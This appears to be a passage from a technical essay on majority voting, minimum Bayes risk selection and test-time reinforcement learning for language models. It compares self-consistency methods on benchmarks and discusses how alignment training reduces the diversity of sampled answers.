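Runs with up to 128 training problems stayed stable for all 600 steps, whereas runs with 512 or more did not. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and the model still improved on two other maths benchmarks. Correct labels can't explain this improvement, so it again suggests that some of the gains come from general habits such as formatting.

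Wang and colleagues tested TTRL on 30 combinations of model and benchmark. By the end of training, it had raised accuracy in 23, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. The largest measured drop was from 39.5% to 10.9%, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice maths. Their own method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close, but it doesn't try to correct wrong majorities. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of the 30 cases.

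Other researchers have changed how the votes count. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards everything except the top answer. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give more weight to solutions whose steps the model is confident about. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further remedies, including checking answers with external tools. Confidence comes from the same model as the votes, so it may share their errors, but an external tool can supply information the model lacks.

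### Voting as a special case

Two letters about the brother's loan will almost never match word for word, so a vote would count each letter only once. Grouping letters by meaning would ignore differences in tone. Prasad and colleagues leave tasks without a clear final answer, such as summarisation, to future work.

A more general rule, minimum Bayes risk selection, doesn't need identical answers. It requires a utility u(y, y′), a number that says how well response y does when compared with response y′. The rule samples n responses and picks the one with the highest average utility against the others:

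score of yᵢ = Σ u(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n − 1), summing over all j other than i.

"Risk" here means expected loss, so minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility. The choice of utility determines what the rule selects:

- **Exact match.** If u is 1 when two final answers are the same and 0 otherwise, the score is the share of other responses with the same answer. This is majority voting.
- **Preference probability.** If u is P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ), the score estimates the response's expected preference against the model's own output. SPPO uses nearly the same average to find the best and worst of five responses.
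- **Similarity.** If u measures how alike two responses are, the rule picks the most typical one.

Suppose a model writes ten letters about the loan. Six are bland, three are good and one is excellent. Two letters of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and two of different kinds 0.3. A good letter beats a bland one with probability 0.7. The excellent letter beats a bland one with probability 0.9 and a good one with 0.8. Letters of the same kind are equally good.

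| Letter | Exact match | Average similarity | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Good | 0 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Excellent | 0 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

Exact match gives no way to choose among the letters, similarity selects a bland one, and preference selects the excellent one. Under similarity, each letter counts as evidence for the letters that resemble it. This makes sense for facts, because a false date is less likely to recur than a true one, but not for quality, because the best letter may be unusual. Under preference, each letter is only compared against the others, so it gains nothing from being common. But these comparisons require a judge, so agreement no longer removes the need for one.

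Training on similarity would make the problem worse. He et al. describe EMPO, a method that groups responses by meaning and rewards each response with the fraction of samples in its group. If the three kinds of letter formed three groups, a bland letter would earn 0.6 and the excellent one 0.1, so training would make excellent letters rarer.

### Choosing the most consistent response

In universal self-consistency, Chen and colleagues put eight responses into one prompt and have the model select the most consistent one, leaving it to judge what counts as agreement. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A separate model rated 67.7% of PaLM 2-L's selected answers as truthful, compared with 62.9% of randomly chosen ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 82.5% and 80.6%.

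The method also raised ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with a reference summary, from 38.5 to 40.2 on government reports. But asking for the "most detailed" summary instead raised it to 42.4, so consistency was not the best criterion even by this rough measure.

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, retested the method on newer models and compared it with their own, which applies the similarity rule. They train a few special tokens to turn each response into a list of numbers summarising its meaning, then pick the response whose numbers are closest on average to the others', giving extra weight to close matches. Each method chose from ten responses.

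| Task and model | Single response | Universal self-consistency | Latent self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 44.2% | 43.5% |
| Truthful answers, Qwen3-8B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 44.9% |
| Truthful answers, Llama-3.3-70B | 48.0% | 50.6% | 48.8% |
| News summaries (ROUGE-1), Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-1), Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 28.6 | 30.3 |
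| News summaries (ROUGE-1), Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4 | 25.4 | 25.4 |

The gains are small and uneven. Each truthfulness figure comes from about 800 questions, so its standard error is about 1.7 points. Universal self-consistency also made summaries slightly worse for two of the three models.

Finding the majority more reliably did not always give better answers. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, latent self-consistency chose a response from the largest agreeing group 93% of the time, compared with 81% for universal self-consistency, but universal self-consistency's choices were truthful slightly more often. Oh and Lee note that a model asked for the most consistent response sometimes reasons its way to a more accurate one outside the majority. Some of the benefit of universal self-consistency may therefore come from using the model as a judge.

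*Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) points out that selecting whole responses is a coarse way to use a sample, and proposes combining segments on which several responses agree. This could help with facts, but it would still give little weight to a good idea that appeared in only one letter. These results all measure truthfulness or overlap with a reference, not which responses readers would prefer.

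### When every sample says the same thing

Agreement is informative only if a model's answers vary more when the model is likely to be wrong. Alignment training can remove this variation. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from an aligned model. When answers were grouped by shared word pairs, all ten fell into a single cluster on 40% of the questions. Grouping them by numerical representations of meaning raised this share to 79%, so it depends heavily on what counts as the same answer.

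To test whether alignment was responsible, Liu compared two versions of Qwen3-14B. The base model's samples formed a single cluster on 1.0% of questions, and the aligned model's did on 28.5%. The share in another model family was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after imitation training and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse, but a rise to 4.0% can't by itself explain Qwen's 28.5%. The effect also depends on the training recipe, since a Tulu 3 model trained with DPO and verifiable rewards had a rate of only 0.5%.

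Ten samples can also miss a model's rarer answers, a problem that McCabe and Huang (2026) address in *SENECA*. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten samples will miss it. This affects the size of Liu's figures more than the comparison between base and aligned models, because the same method was used for both.

Suppose that before alignment a model gives the right answer to one question 80% of the time. On another question, its most common answer is wrong and appears 30% of the time, with the rest scattered. The lower agreement on the second question is a useful sign that the answer may be wrong. If training then makes both answers unanimous, that sign disappears, but the second answer is still wrong. On the questions where all ten answers matched, Liu found that disagreement between samples was no better than chance at identifying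 errors. Token probabilities still gave a weak signal, ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 60% of the time.

Training on votes can also shrink the benefit of voting. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, a vote over eight solutions beat a single solution on GSM8K by 10.6 points before training and by 7.2 points after two rounds. When all the solutions agree, voting is no better than taking a single sample, and a reward for matching the majority gives GRPO no training signal.

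Different models may not give independent opinions either, since *Artificial Hivemind* found that they can produce similar metaphors. If they all write the same cautious letter about the loan, the cause may be good judgement or similar training. Choosing by expected preference would help little, because each letter would beat the others about half the time.
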